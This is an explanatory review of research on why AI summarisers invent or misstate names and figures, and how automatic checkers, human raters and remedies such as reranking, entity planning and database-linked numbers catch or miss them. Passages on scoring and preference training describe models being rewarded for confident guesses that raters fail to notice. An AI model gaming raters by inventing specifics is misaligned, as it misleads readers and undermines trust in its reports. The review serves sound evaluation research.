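In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for what makes a model answer or decline. They gave ten open models questions, including some whose accompanying passages lacked the answer. Just before each model began to write, they compared its score for the most likely first token of an answer with its score for the most likely first token of a reply like "I don't know".

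In one unanswerable case, the token for answering scored 3.25 higher than the token for not answering. Because these scores are logarithmic, answering was about 26 times as likely (e^3.25). On average, the models favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, with a range from 11% to 41%. They still favoured answering less on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, so they partly distinguished the two kinds.

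Nguyen and colleagues found that parts of the earlier layers promoted answering, while parts of the later layers counteracted this, often too weakly. They describe this as a failure of control, not knowledge. In support of their view, a small program that read the activity of these parts made the right decision about whether to answer 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did by default. But making the parts that promote declining up to a thousand times stronger hardly reduced the unsupported answers, so weakness can't be the whole explanation.

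Whether a model supplies a value also seems to depend on whether a name is familiar. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes features (patterns of internal activity that correspond to a concept) that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, Claude declined by default when researchers asked about Michael Batkin, a person they had made up. When they artificially activated the signal for a familiar name, Claude invented details about him.

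The same failure can occur without any interference. A familiar name, such as that of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, can suppress the refusal even when the model lacks the particular fact. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2024) reports similar features in open models. Strengthening these features could make a chat model refuse questions about people it knew of or invent facts about people it didn't.

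If this carries over to news, the riskiest names may be half-familiar ones, such as a backbench MP's or a regional police chief's, which the model might recognise without having learned the person's age or current job. But these experiments used direct questions, where the alternative to inventing an answer is to decline. They don't show whether the same features influence a summariser's choice to add a first name or job title.

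### What this explains in a summary

The theory of one-off facts is about recall without a source, whereas a summariser can read the article. The theory fits best when a summary adds something the article lacks, such as Jack Lam's first name or the county around Wimblington. If the training text mentions that fact once or never, the model may spread its probability over many candidates. Once it has started a phrase that calls for the fact, it will probably write a wrong one.

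The theory may also apply when a figure is in the article but the model fails to retrieve it, since the model then has little more to go on than if it had no article. Kalai and colleagues similarly argue that when a model's search for information doesn't produce a confident answer, ordinary scoring still rewards a guess.

The theory explains much less about why a model fails to use a fact in the text it is summarising. If a summary gives the 2014 toll for Sunday's eruption when the source contained the right one, the model may have been confident in the wrong figure. Penalising guesses would not discourage that mistake. Kalai and colleagues allow for errors that come from a poor model, such as miscounting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but that category doesn't identify what went wrong inside the model. The research on attention and binding is more useful for explaining these errors.

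The scoring argument also needs some adjustment, because a summary that leaves out a death toll, unlike a blank answer, can still score points for its other words. ROUGE, for example, counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. If the reference is "Six people died in Sunday's eruption", a summary that leaves out "six" matches five of the six words, and so does one that says "nine" instead. If the score counts only how much of the reference the summary covers, a wrong toll scores the same as no toll, and a correct guess scores higher.

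A balanced version of ROUGE also counts how much of the summary matches the reference. It gives 1 for the right toll, 0.91 for no toll and 0.83 for the wrong one. Guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than about 45% sure of the toll. The incentive to guess matters most for the older, fine-tuned summarisers, which researchers usually compared using ROUGE.

Google's FACTS test creates the opposite incentive, because one unsupported claim fails the whole response. If its judges accept a summary without the toll, even a model that is 95% sure of the figure scores better on average by leaving it out. A developer who trained only for that score could end up with safe summaries with hardly any figures.

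## Why do readers and automatic checks miss these errors?

Developers can penalise an invented figure only if a person or a program notices it. For many years the usual check was ROUGE, which compares a summary with a reference summary. A single wrong number hardly changes its score.

### Why ROUGE misses a wrong figure

ROUGE has several versions. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L measures the longest run of words that both texts contain in the same order, ignoring any words in between. Suppose the reference summary is this 20-word sentence:

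- **Reference:** Six people died on Sunday when a volcano erupted in western Indonesia and rescue teams are still searching for survivors

Two models write 20-word summaries of the same article:

- **Wrong toll:** Nine people died on Sunday when a volcano erupted in western Indonesia and rescue teams are still searching for survivors
- **Faithful paraphrase:** A volcanic eruption in the west of Indonesia killed six on Sunday and crews continue looking for anyone left alive

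| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong toll | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Faithful paraphrase | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The summary with the wrong toll matches 19 of the 20 words and 18 of the 19 pairs. The paraphrase is entirely accurate but shares only eight words and one pair ("on Sunday"). In a 100-word summary, one wrong number would leave 99% of the words matching.

The summary that called Zac Goldsmith "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" and declared him mayor scored 45.7 out of 100 on ROUGE-1. The best system averaged 38.4 across the 500 articles that Maynez and colleagues studied. Of the five summaries of the Goldsmith article, the only one without an error did score highest, at 66.7, but it was also close to the BBC's own wording. That wording included "2016", so a summary could gain points by adding a year that the article lacked.

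Maynez and colleagues measured how well several automatic scores tracked human judgements of faithfulness, using a rank correlation where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. The correlation was 0.197 for ROUGE-1 and 0.190 for BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words instead of their spelling. An entailment check, which compares the summary with the article, did best at 0.431. These figures are for one-sentence summaries from old models, but most later checkers also use the article.

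### Three ways to check against the article

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The 2020 version was trained on pairs of single sentences but was used to compare a sentence with a whole article. It classified 20% of the BBC's own introductions as contradicting their articles, although annotators found misused article material in only 7.4% of them. Later entailment checkers compare smaller pieces of text or are trained on examples closer to the task.

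A second method splits the summary into separate claims and checks each one. "The volcano erupted on Sunday, killing nine" becomes one claim about the day and another about the toll, so a correct day can't make up for a wrong toll. But more checks bring more false alarms. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of sound claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject about 40% of summaries that contain ten claims, all of them sound (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

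The third method is to give a general language model the article and the summary and ask for a verdict. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, compared all three methods on four collections of summaries that people had labelled. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty summaries a checker catches and the share of sound ones it accepts. Guessing scores 50%. The table shows averages over the four collections, with the better of two prompts for GPT-4o and o3-mini on whole summaries:

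| Checker | Whole summary at once | Claim by claim |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck (355 million parameters) | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open (110 million) | 65.8% | 67.1% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck (7 billion) | 73.5% | 71.2% |
| o3-mini | 76.2% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4o | 77.4% | 73.0% |

Splitting the summary into claims helped the two smallest checkers and hurt the larger ones. The prompts for GPT-4o and o3-mini also differed between the columns, which may explain some of their drop.

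Claim-by-claim checking looks better for measuring how much of a text is wrong. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers altered more and more of the facts in a set of answers. The score from a claim-based method fell steadily from 1 to about 0.2, close to the share of facts still unaltered at the end. Models that judged each answer as a whole tracked the changes less reliably.

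### FaithBench

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) designed *FaithBench* to be difficult, and it was the hardest of the four collections for every large judge. They started with summaries by ten models from eight families, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They chose passages whose summaries popular checkers often disagreed about, and people then labelled 660 summaries. The best checker, GPT-4-Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 58%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 45%, which is worse than guessing.

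Those scores are a poor guide to how checkers perform on ordinary summaries. When checkers disagree about a summary, at least one must be wrong, so choosing such summaries partly guaranteed low scores. That choice left out many errors that every checker would have caught. Bao and colleagues also counted "questionable" cases as errors, although people disagree about them. When Tamber and colleagues left out the questionable cases and the harmless additions, the best unaided judge, o3-mini, scored 68.8%.

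Showing the judge human notes on nine other summaries of the same article raised this to 84.0%. The judge still accepted 74 of the 396 summaries that contained a clear error, or 19%, and rejected 13% of the sound ones. The notes probably helped because different models tend to make errors in the same parts of an article. News organisations can't easily copy this method, because a new story has no annotated summaries to show the judge.

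### How often do checkers catch a changed name or number?

Altered figures may be among the easier errors to catch when the checker has the source. In *Beyond Binary Detection*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) had a model write wrong answers to questions about company filings, grouped by type of error. Their first checker, also a language model, missed 6.8% of the wrong numbers, 11.1% of the wrong dates and 17.6% of the wrong names, but 38.2% of the reasoning errors. It caught small edits more often than large rewrites. These rates are rough, since the same checker was 100% accurate on dates and 73% accurate on names in a separate comparison in the paper.

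An improved version missed only about 1% of the wrong numbers, but its instructions included the correct answer, which nobody has when checking a new summary. In the filings data's original collection of answers, the hallucinated ones averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0, so a checker could do fairly well there just by rejecting long answers.

Fact-checking gives a more direct test of numbers. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) took claims that fact-checkers had found true, changed the number in each and had models check the altered claims against the evidence. In their opening example, a company's revenue is 5,000,000 dollars in the evidence and "fifty million dollars" in the altered claim, and the model accepts the claim. The altered figure is ten times too large, but it is written in words and the evidence uses digits, so the two are hard to compare by appearance.

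*Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. GPT-5.4 Pro rejected 90% of claims with a random replacement number and 86% of those with a wrong number in a different form, such as "six percent" for 3.5%. GPT-5 had done almost as well a year earlier, with 89% and 86%. GPT-5.4 Pro also accepted only 78% of the true claims in their original form, so it may have rejected some of the altered claims because it tends to reject claims in general.

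When the researchers replaced the digits with # symbols, GPT-5.4 Pro still labeled 83% of the claims true. They counted this as a mistake, which is debatable, since a claim with missing digits isn't exactly false. But the result suggests that the other words in a claim can be enough for a model to label it true.

Training can make an automatic checker worse at catching wrong numbers. Before fine-tuning, a small Qwen model rejected 87% of claims with random replacement numbers. After fine-tuning on ordinary true and false claims, it rejected only 12.5%. It had probably learned what true claims tend to look like, and a claim with a changed number looks almost the same. Another copy, which also trained on claims with altered numbers, rejected 99.5%.

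Simpler programs can miss far more. Li and Liu compared their automatic detector with human labels on 50 financial texts. When it flagged an amount as unsupported by the source, it was right 95% of the time, but it missed 47% of the unsupported amounts that people had confirmed.

When errors are rare, even a good checker can raise mostly false alarms. In the browser audit, about 1% of the sentences reviewed by hand contained a made-up claim. Suppose a checker catches 90% of such sentences and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In 1,000 sentences, it would correctly flag nine and wrongly flag about 50, so only about 15% of its alarms would be real. An editor can reduce the false alarms by making the checker less sensitive, but it will then miss more made-up claims.

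### A score designed for quantities

Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, propose separate scores for names, relations and quantities, which they combine into a single index. For the quantity score, a program collects the numbers in the article, the reference summary and the new summary. Two numbers match if any of these holds:

- They are equal once written the same way, as with 2,500 and 2.5K.
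- They differ by no more than 5%.
- One follows from others by arithmetic, such as a half-year total from two quarters.
- They refer to the same date or time.

The 5% tolerance lets a summary round 2,487,000 to 2.5 million. It also makes 49% of the vote match 51%, although one is a minority and the other a majority. The arithmetic rule could also let errors through, because a news article with 14 numbers has 91 pairs, and so up to 182 sums and differences that a wrong figure might match by chance. It is unclear how many of these combinations the program allows.

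A correct number can still belong to the wrong event. The program does record the words around each number, but it uses them only to choose between several matching numbers. Take the article with two death tolls, six on Sunday and nine in 2014, and suppose that the reference mentions only the six. The score rises with the numbers that the summary shares with the reference, and falls with those that are only in the summary or that it shares only with the article. Counting just the tolls, the formula gives:

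| The summary says | Quantity score |
|---|---|
| Sunday's eruption killed six | 0.51 |
| Sunday's eruption killed nine | 0.34 |
| The 2014 eruption killed nine | 0.34 |
| Sunday's eruption killed eleven | 0.30 |

The program gives the second summary, which is false, the same score as the third, which is true. It marks both down for using a number that the reference left out, and it doesn't count the nine as invented in either. If the reference mentioned both tolls, a summary that swapped them would get the same score as a correct one. The name-matching measure by Nan and colleagues has a similar weakness, since it checks whether a name is in the article but not what the person did.

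The score can catch figures with no match at all. In one of the paper's examples, a summary that gave a company's growth as 18% instead of 12% scored 0.36 for quantities and about 0.9 for names and relations.

Katwe and colleagues report a correlation of 0.66 between the combined index and human ratings of 16 summarisers, but those ratings average four qualities, including coherence and relevance. The correlation with ratings of consistency, the quality closest to faithfulness, was 0.25 for the combined index and 0.07 for the quantity score. Annotators had given 82% of the summaries full marks for consistency, so there was little variation for any score to match. Katwe and colleagues also mention separate human ratings of numerical faithfulness, but say in their ethics statement that they collected no new human data.

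### Asking the model again

Some checks ask the model the same thing several times and treat disagreement as a sign of guessing, without consulting the article. The usual measure, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and is zero when they all have the same meaning.

*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested this check on seven kinds of task, including summarizing made-up financial texts with easily confused names. In 99% of the cases where the summary contained a hallucination, all the samples fell into one group, so the check gave no warning.

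The model may have made the same mistake every time. The program may also have missed real disagreements, because it grouped summaries by overall similarity, and two summaries that differ in one figure are very similar. For GPT-5.4, a measure that kept small differences in similarity ranked a hallucinated summary above a sound one 75% of the time, while ordinary semantic entropy did no better than chance. This suggests that the program missed disagreements, at least for this model. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, the finer measure did no better than chance either.

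### What people notice

A reader who has only the summary must judge by whether something looks wrong. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) compares mistakes that people make in Japanese with wrong answers from language models. People sometimes write a number with too many or too few digits, or use the wrong unit, and these slips can look odd enough for a reader to notice. Only one of the 620 wrong answers from models contained such a slip or a wrongly converted character. Most of the wrong numbers had as many digits as the right ones, and many wrong names were of the same type as the right name, such as one former prime minister in place of another. Many of the wrong numbers came from a collection of errors that researchers had deliberately prompted, so they may not be typical.

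Annotators have the article and know that they are looking for errors, so they probably catch more than ordinary readers do. Most of the 11 people who labelled FaithBench were experts on hallucination, and half had published on it at leading conferences. The passages were short, mostly under 400 words, and a tool highlighted the sentences closest in meaning to the part of the summary they selected. Even so, when they worked independently, their agreement could be as low as 0, the level expected by chance, though it rose a good deal after they discussed their differences. Bao and colleagues conclude that even experienced professionals can miss hallucinations.

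Annotators may also forgive a small error in a summary that is otherwise right. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether annotators follow that rule, although most collections have only one human label per summary. They had five open models score each sentence 1 if the article supported it and 0 if not. For a summary with two good sentences and one bad one, the strict rule gives the lowest score, 0, and averaging gives 0.67. The average matched the human labels better than the lowest score did for all five models on two of the four collections, and for three of the five on the others.

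This evidence is weaker than it looks. One of the two clear results comes from HaluEval, where the "faithful" summaries are the original references and the others are altered versions. Its labels therefore seem to reflect where each summary came from, not how anyone weighed its sentences. In the other collection, reviewers found that more than half of the sampled sentences were fragments or too unclear to judge. The strict rule is also more sensitive to the models' own mistakes, because one false alarm reduces the whole score to 0. The researchers calculated how accurate the models had to be for the comparison to work, and all five appeared accurate enough, but the samples from two of the collections were too small to be sure.

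The errors that Zhang and colleagues confirmed by hand are more convincing. In two further collections, people had labelled each sentence separately. The researchers split these sentences into smaller claims and looked for sentences that people had approved but in which all five models rejected at least one claim. These made up 13.9% of the approved sentences in the first collection and 9.8% in the second. The researchers read ten from each and confirmed errors in four from the first and five from the second. If those small samples are typical, annotators missed an error in about one approved sentence in twenty, not counting errors that the models also missed.

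Several of the confirmed errors involve specifics. One summary refers to Resolution 20-0386, but the source has 21-0386. Another says that sales-tax collection increased by 40%. The number is right, but collection rose to 40% from 32% a year earlier, an increase of eight percentage points. A third says that a resolution passed with unanimous support, although the source says only that "the ayes have it".

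Errors that human labelers miss also distort the tests of automatic checkers, because a checker that flags the wrong resolution number loses a point for disagreeing with the human label.

### Do human ratings reward invented details?

Many developers train models on human preferences. Raters compare two responses, a second model learns to predict which one they will choose, and the developer trains the language model to write responses that the second model predicts raters will prefer. If raters like precise summaries and rarely check the figures, this training could reward the language model for inventing them.

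Suppose that one summary gives a death toll and another only calls the eruption deadly. A rater who sees nothing wrong prefers the one with the toll with probability s, and a rater who notices a wrong toll always picks the other. If a share w of the tolls are wrong and raters notice a share d of those, the probability that the summary with the toll wins is

s × (1 − w × d)

Suppose s = 0.7 and w = 0.8, so four out of five tolls are wrong. If raters notice 20% of the wrong tolls, they still prefer the summary with a toll 59% of the time, and training will favour guessing. Training stops favouring guessing only when raters notice more than about 36% of the errors.

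The figures are made up, and the real values are uncertain. The errors in approved sentences suggest that d can be low. Zhang and colleagues say that models trained on such labels may inherit the annotators' leniency, but they did not test this by training any models. Raters may also like an exact toll because it sounds more confident than "deadly".

However, readers preferred GPT-3's summaries to those of fine-tuned models, even though GPT-3 gave fewer specifics on CNN articles. The summaries also differed in other ways, but the readers evidently did not choose by the number of details, so s may be lower than 0.7. Raters also sometimes notice added details. Crowd workers judged the BBC's introductions unfaithful more often than not, though several added details in a single sentence are easier to spot than one wrong digit in a long paragraph.

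So preference training may well reward some invented specifics, but none of these studies shows that it has made summaries less faithful. The effect depends on how carefully the raters check. If raters in the example noticed 90% of the wrong tolls, they would prefer the summary with a toll only 20% of the time, and the same training would teach the model to leave the toll out.

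## Which remedies work, and what do they reveal about the causes?

If a proposed cause is real, a remedy that acts on it should reduce the errors. Removing training examples with unsupported names made BART add fewer such names, and giving the article more weight during decoding corrected some answers that had come from the model's memory. Other remedies change the finished summary or the order in which the model writes it. These can show whether the model could have written a correct summary and what prevented it from doing so.

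### Choosing among several summaries

When beam search returns a summary with a wrong number, a lower-ranked candidate may contain the right one. Zhao and colleagues built a checker to find it and named it HERMAN, after a fact-checker in an American sitcom. It works in three steps:

1. A program finds the dates, counts, sums of money and other quantities in XSum's reference summaries. It labels each reference "verified", then makes an "unverified" copy by swapping in another quantity of the same type from the article.
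2. A small neural network reads the article with each version and learns to tell the two apart.
3. The trained network scores every candidate from the beam search, and the highest-scoring one becomes the summary.

The network labelled 80% of its test examples correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. It kept BART's original first choice only 17% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether HERMAN's choices were better by showing three volunteers 37 pairs of summaries that differed in one quantity. All three agreed on 19 pairs, preferring HERMAN's choice in 12 and the original in seven. If the two were equally good, HERMAN would do at least this well by chance about 18% of the time, so the test is too small to show which is better.

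When an article reported 1,440 cuts to savings rates in a year, HERMAN replaced a summary that said "more than 1,500" with one that correctly said "more than 1,000". But it also rejected a summary that correctly gave a dead girl's age as three and chose one that said six. Another article said that a tax on insurance would rise from 6% to 9.5%. The original summary said premiums would rise by 9%, and HERMAN chose one that said 9.5%. The volunteers preferred HERMAN's choice, but both summaries are wrong, because the tax rose by 3.5 percentage points.

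For 21 pairs, at least two volunteers found both summaries equally unfaithful. Either the beam contained no candidate with the right number, or HERMAN did not select it. Its training data may be part of the cause. Most XSum references with quantities have no exact match in the article, yet HERMAN's training treats them all as verified, while every "unverified" quantity comes from the article. A network trained this way could learn to rank numbers from the article lower when it should rank them higher.

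### Replacing suspect details

Reranking can't supply a number that is missing from every candidate, but the method in *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* can. It looks for names and quantities in the summary that don't appear in the article and replaces each with one of the same type that does. A classifier then scores the original and the new versions, and the highest-scoring one becomes the summary. The training examples avoid HERMAN's problem because the only references they include are those whose names and quantities all appear in the article.

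The method changed 13.3% of BART's summaries of XSum articles. Two experts judged 95 of those:

| Judgement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 23.8% | 59.5% |
| Outside material (extrinsic) | 71.7% | 9.2% |
| Misused article material (intrinsic) | 1.7% | 29.1% |

The method left most summaries unchanged, so a gain of 36 points among those it changed raises the overall share of faithful summaries by only about five points.

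Outside material fell by 62.5 points, but misuse rose by 27.4. Every replacement comes from the article, so any wrong one counts as misuse. Even so, the size of the rise shows that spotting a detail from outside the article is much easier than finding the right replacement. The method correctly changed an oil spill compensation fund from $9.6bn to $7.8bn, the figure in the article. But it also changed Helmut Kohl's age at death from 87, which was correct but missing from the article, to 39. Deleting the age would have been safer, but the method could only replace a detail or keep it. It also changed the number of fugitives from three, which readers could infer from the article, to two.

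### Is the detail in the article?

The replacement method and many simpler filters both begin by checking whether a detail appears in the source. Akani, Favre and colleagues (2023) measured how reliable this check is in *Reducing named entity hallucination risk to ensure faithful summary generation*. Three annotators judged 290 names and quantities in 50 BART summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles. The summaries misused about 10% of the details that appeared in the article, while readers could infer 29% of the details that did not appear there.

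About 80% of the details were in the article. For every 100 details, the check would pass 80, including eight wrong ones, and flag 20, including about six legitimate inferences. It would miss more than a third of the errors. The sample was chosen to include many unmatched details, so the proportions in ordinary summaries will differ.

Akani and colleagues then had BART write 77 versions of each summary and, among those with the fewest details from outside the article, kept the most probable. On XSum, this reduced the share of outside details to 6.9%, compared with 27.7% for ordinary beam search. But annotators who checked ten of the selected summaries found only 62% of the details correct in context, up from 49%. Ten summaries is a very small sample, but the gap between the 93% of details that appeared in the article and the 62% that were correct suggests that many errors involve real details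 in the wrong place.

The check is likely to miss even more errors in newer models' summaries, because *HALoGEN* found that few of their errors involved content from outside the article. If a summary gives the 2014 eruption's toll as the toll for Sunday's eruption, the number passes the check because it appears in the article.

### Planning the details first

A model that has written "killing at least" has to produce a number even if it has no good candidate. *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization* (Narayan, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) introduces FROST, a method that puts a list of the names, dates and numbers in each reference summary in front of that summary during training. The model learns to write the list first and then a summary that follows it, so it produces the number before the wording around it.

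In one BBC story, the English football club Walsall signed a defender named Leahy from Falkirk. The article gave neither his first name nor the length of his contract. FROST first produced the plan "Walsall, Falkirk, Liam Leahy, two", then wrote that Walsall had signed Liam Leahy on a two-year deal, though his first name is Luke. Planning didn't stop FROST from guessing the missing details. It made the guesses in the plan, before it wrote the summary.

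However, a program can easily remove guesses from a list by deleting any item that isn't in the article, and the model can then write the summary from the shortened list. After the program deleted "Liam" and "two", the model wrote that Walsall had signed "Leahy on a free transfer". This removed the false first name, but also the contract length, which the journalist had reported as two years. The model still added that the transfer was free, which looks doubtful because a version trained on cleaner data gave the same player "an undisclosed fee".

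The table covers articles whose reference summaries contain details missing from the article, where guessing is most likely. Raters scored summaries of 50 such articles from 1 to 5:

| Method | Details found in the article | Faithfulness rating |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | 36.1% | 3.15 |
| Plan | 35.7% | 3.31 |
| Plan with outside details deleted | 74.6% | 3.53 |
| No plan, filtered training data | 50.1% | 3.37 |
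| Plan with outside details deleted, filtered training data | 82.6% | 3.85 |

Planning alone, in which the models chose the details before writing the summary, made almost no difference to the share of details found in the article. It should have helped if the models had added details mainly because a phrase they had already written required them. A better explanation is that the models learned from XSum's reference summaries to include details from outside the article, and so put them in their plans too.

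Deleting the guesses doubled the share. The model could evidently write a sentence without the missing value if the value was removed before it began the sentence. But it didn't always follow the plan, and about a quarter of the details still came from outside the article. On easier articles, whose references contained no outside details, the raters found no significant differences between the methods.

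### Copying more or saying less

A summary can also avoid wrong details by including fewer details. If each detail has a 99% chance of being right, cutting a summary from ten details to five lowers its chance of containing an error from 9.6% to 4.9%, though the model is no more accurate on any one detail. Zhao and colleagues saw a version of this when they compared HERMAN with choosing the shortest of BART's candidate summaries. The shortest summaries had a higher ROUGE-1 score than HERMAN's, 45.4 against 44.8, but contained fewer quantities, an average of 0.69 against 0.92.

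Another easy way for a model to make fewer errors is to copy more of the article's wording. Errors rise with rewording, as *FEQA* (2020) also reported, so a method that seems to improve a model's understanding may only make it copy more.

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, found a way to separate the effect of copying from other improvements in faithfulness. They measured copying by coverage, the percentage of a summary's words that come from the source. They sorted Gigaword's training headlines into four groups by coverage and trained a separate BART model on each, with no other attempt to improve faithfulness. Annotators then judged the models' headlines for 200 articles. Between the model that copied least and the one that copied most, coverage rose from 50% to 87% and the faithfulness score rose from 71.8% to 89.2%.

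These four models form a baseline curve. A method makes a real gain only if it is more faithful than the curve predicts for its level of copying. The last column below estimates that prediction by drawing straight lines between the four models:

| Model | Coverage | Faithful | Predicted by the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART trained on all the headlines | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
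| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% |

Loss truncation, which skips the hardest training examples, beat ordinary BART by 3.8 points but did not beat the curve. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the gains from such methods come from extra copying. That seems too strong for these figures, because the curve is nearly flat at this point and the extra copying should have added only about 0.6 points. Still, loss truncation did no better than the much simpler method of training on headlines that stay closer to their articles.

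The selector, the paper's own method, takes one headline from each of the four models and picks the least copied one that an automatic checker accepts. Its results were above the curve, with less copying than ordinary BART and slightly more faithfulness.

When human judgements replaced the automatic checker, 98% of the chosen headlines were faithful, but coverage was only 64%. For almost every article, at least one of the four models had written a faithful headline, so recognising a faithful headline was harder than writing one. However, Gigaword's headlines summarise a single sentence, and a full article gives a model many more ways to make mistakes.

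### Instructions and quotations

People who use current models seldom retrain them or inspect the candidate summaries from a beam search. Their simplest remedy is to tell the model to use only the article. This addresses the competition between what the model learned in training and what the article says. In Jeripity Venkata's tests, an explicit instruction made models follow the supplied text.

It doesn't prevent every error in a summary. Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, used a plain prompt that already told the model to avoid introducing information missing from the text. Two raters scored the results from 1 to 5 on research papers, scientific tables and how-to guides:

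| Method | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, plain prompt | 4.22 | 3.82 | 4.03 |
| GPT-4.1, extracting key sentences first | 3.98 | 2.77 | 4.42 |
| GPT-4.1, choosing the best of three summaries | 4.27 | 3.72 | 4.20 |
| GPT-5, plain prompt | 4.42 | 4.48 | 3.17 |

These scores can't show how much the instruction helped, because the plain prompt included it. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation* (2025) examines more elaborate prompts, but it measures hallucination indirectly, by how closely a summary matches a reference text. Like ROUGE, such a measure can easily miss one wrong figure.

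Extracting sentences before writing should help if the model's main difficulty is finding the right passage. In this test, it made summaries shorter and much less complete, with no sign that they became more faithful. The model still had access to the whole document while writing, and it extracted important sentences rather than evidence for each figure, so a stricter version might do better. Having GPT-4.1 choose among three of its own summaries, a newer method similar to HERMAN's reranking, barely changed faithfulness.

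Splitting up a text can also separate a number from its conditions. In another of Yuan and Zhang's methods, GPT-4.1 summarised sections separately and then combined the summaries. A guide to cutting vegetables recommended pieces two to three inches long for cooking and allowed longer ones for eating raw. The combined summary gave two to three inches for everything. The figure is in the source, so a quotation containing only the figure would have seemed to support the summary.

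One clear advantage of quotations is that a program can search the article for the exact words. This is useful because models sometimes alter quotations. *RA-MTR* (2025) describes how Llama 3, asked to extract a quotation from a poem, added the words "Sweet dewdrops" from the accompanying text. Some evidence also suggests that models that copy more invent less. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) found this pattern across six models that answered 839 questions from supplied documents, but the models differed in many other ways, so copying may not be the reason.

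Giving a model more time to reason does not reliably make its summaries more faithful. Yuan and Zhang found that GPT-5's scores on automatic faithfulness measures fell as it reasoned more. On CNN/DailyMail articles, one such score for Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 0.49 to 0.62 with a small reasoning allowance, then fell to 0.53 with a larger one.

### A second pass

A language model can also check a finished summary and correct it. *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries* (Lee, Li and Ouyang, 2025) tests this on news summaries written by older models. A language model first scores the summary from 1 to 5. If the score is below 5, the same model, in a new session, identifies the wrong words and rewrites the summary. The model then scores the new version, and the cycle repeats up to five times.

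With Llama 3.3 70B, an automatic score based on answering questions from the article rose from 2.43 to 3.64. Two other automatic scores barely rose, from 0.795 to 0.803 and from 0.374 to 0.392. Lee and colleagues also report an editing success rate of 98.6%, but that counts every faulty summary the model changed, whether or not the change made it correct. They found an improvement of about 50% between the first and last rounds, so one round often leaves something to fix.

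The editor can correct only the summaries that the critic flags. Llama's balanced accuracy as a critic was about 75%. Suppose it catches 75% of faulty summaries and wrongly flags 25% of sound ones, and that 100 summaries in 1,000 contain an invented claim. The editor then receives 75 faulty summaries and 225 sound ones. If it repairs 80% of the faulty ones, 60 improve. The pass does more harm than good only if the editor spoils more than 60 of the 225 sound ones, or about 27%. A careful editor should stay below that, but the 25 faulty summaries that the critic missed remain uncorrected.

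When Lee and colleagues ran the critic and editor in one session, the editing success rate fell sharply. They don't establish why, but the drop is a reason for chatbot users to check a summary in a new conversation with the article pasted in again.

*Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) proposes a more elaborate check, which compares each claim with several sources and several model judges. Outside sources could have confirmed Kohl's age, a true detail that a strict check would remove. But they could also lead the check to approve true claims that the article never made, so it would no longer measure faithfulness to the article. Summaries of several articles are harder still, and *NTS-CoT* (2026), a study of news timelines, notes that earlier prompting and editing methods rarely deal with them.

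### Numbers tied to a database

Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, moves the check out of the language model altogether. Solatorio, who works at the World Bank, describes a system with four steps:

1. A program retrieves records from a trusted database. Each has an identifier, a subject, a place, a date, a value and a unit.
2. The model writes its answer and attaches a record's identifier to each number.
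3. Before the answer appears on screen, ordinary software looks up each record and compares the two values.
4. Numbers that match get a visible mark. A number with no identifier appears without a mark, and one that fails the comparison gets a warning.

The provider decides what counts as a match. In the demonstration, the database gave the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 as 5.69201612823412%, and the model wrote 5.69%. The rule required exact equality, so the software displayed a warning. A looser rule accepts two values if they round to the same number. If values are rounded to whole numbers, 5.7% matches 6%, but under the paper's formula it also matches 6.4%.

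Solatorio proves that the software never marks a number as verified unless it matches the record under the chosen rule. That is a stronger guarantee than a language model acting as a judge can give, but it covers only the marked numbers. The model can still write a wrong number without an identifier, and readers will see it. The paper includes a demonstration and mentions early experiments in which models attached identifiers reasonably often, but it reports no error rates, so it doesn't show how many wrong figures the software would prevent in news summaries.

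Checking numbers against a database suits stories about official statistics, company results or elections, where a database already exists. For most other news, somebody would first have to turn the article into records. If a language model did that, it could put the wrong date or place in a record, and the software would then check a number against that incorrect record.

The check also compares only the values, not the sentence around them. Suppose the database holds both death tolls for the volcano, six from Sunday's eruption and nine from the one in 2014. If the model writes that Sunday's eruption killed nine and attaches the identifier of the 2014 record, the values match and the nine gets its mark. A reader could catch the mistake by opening the details behind the mark and noticing the year.
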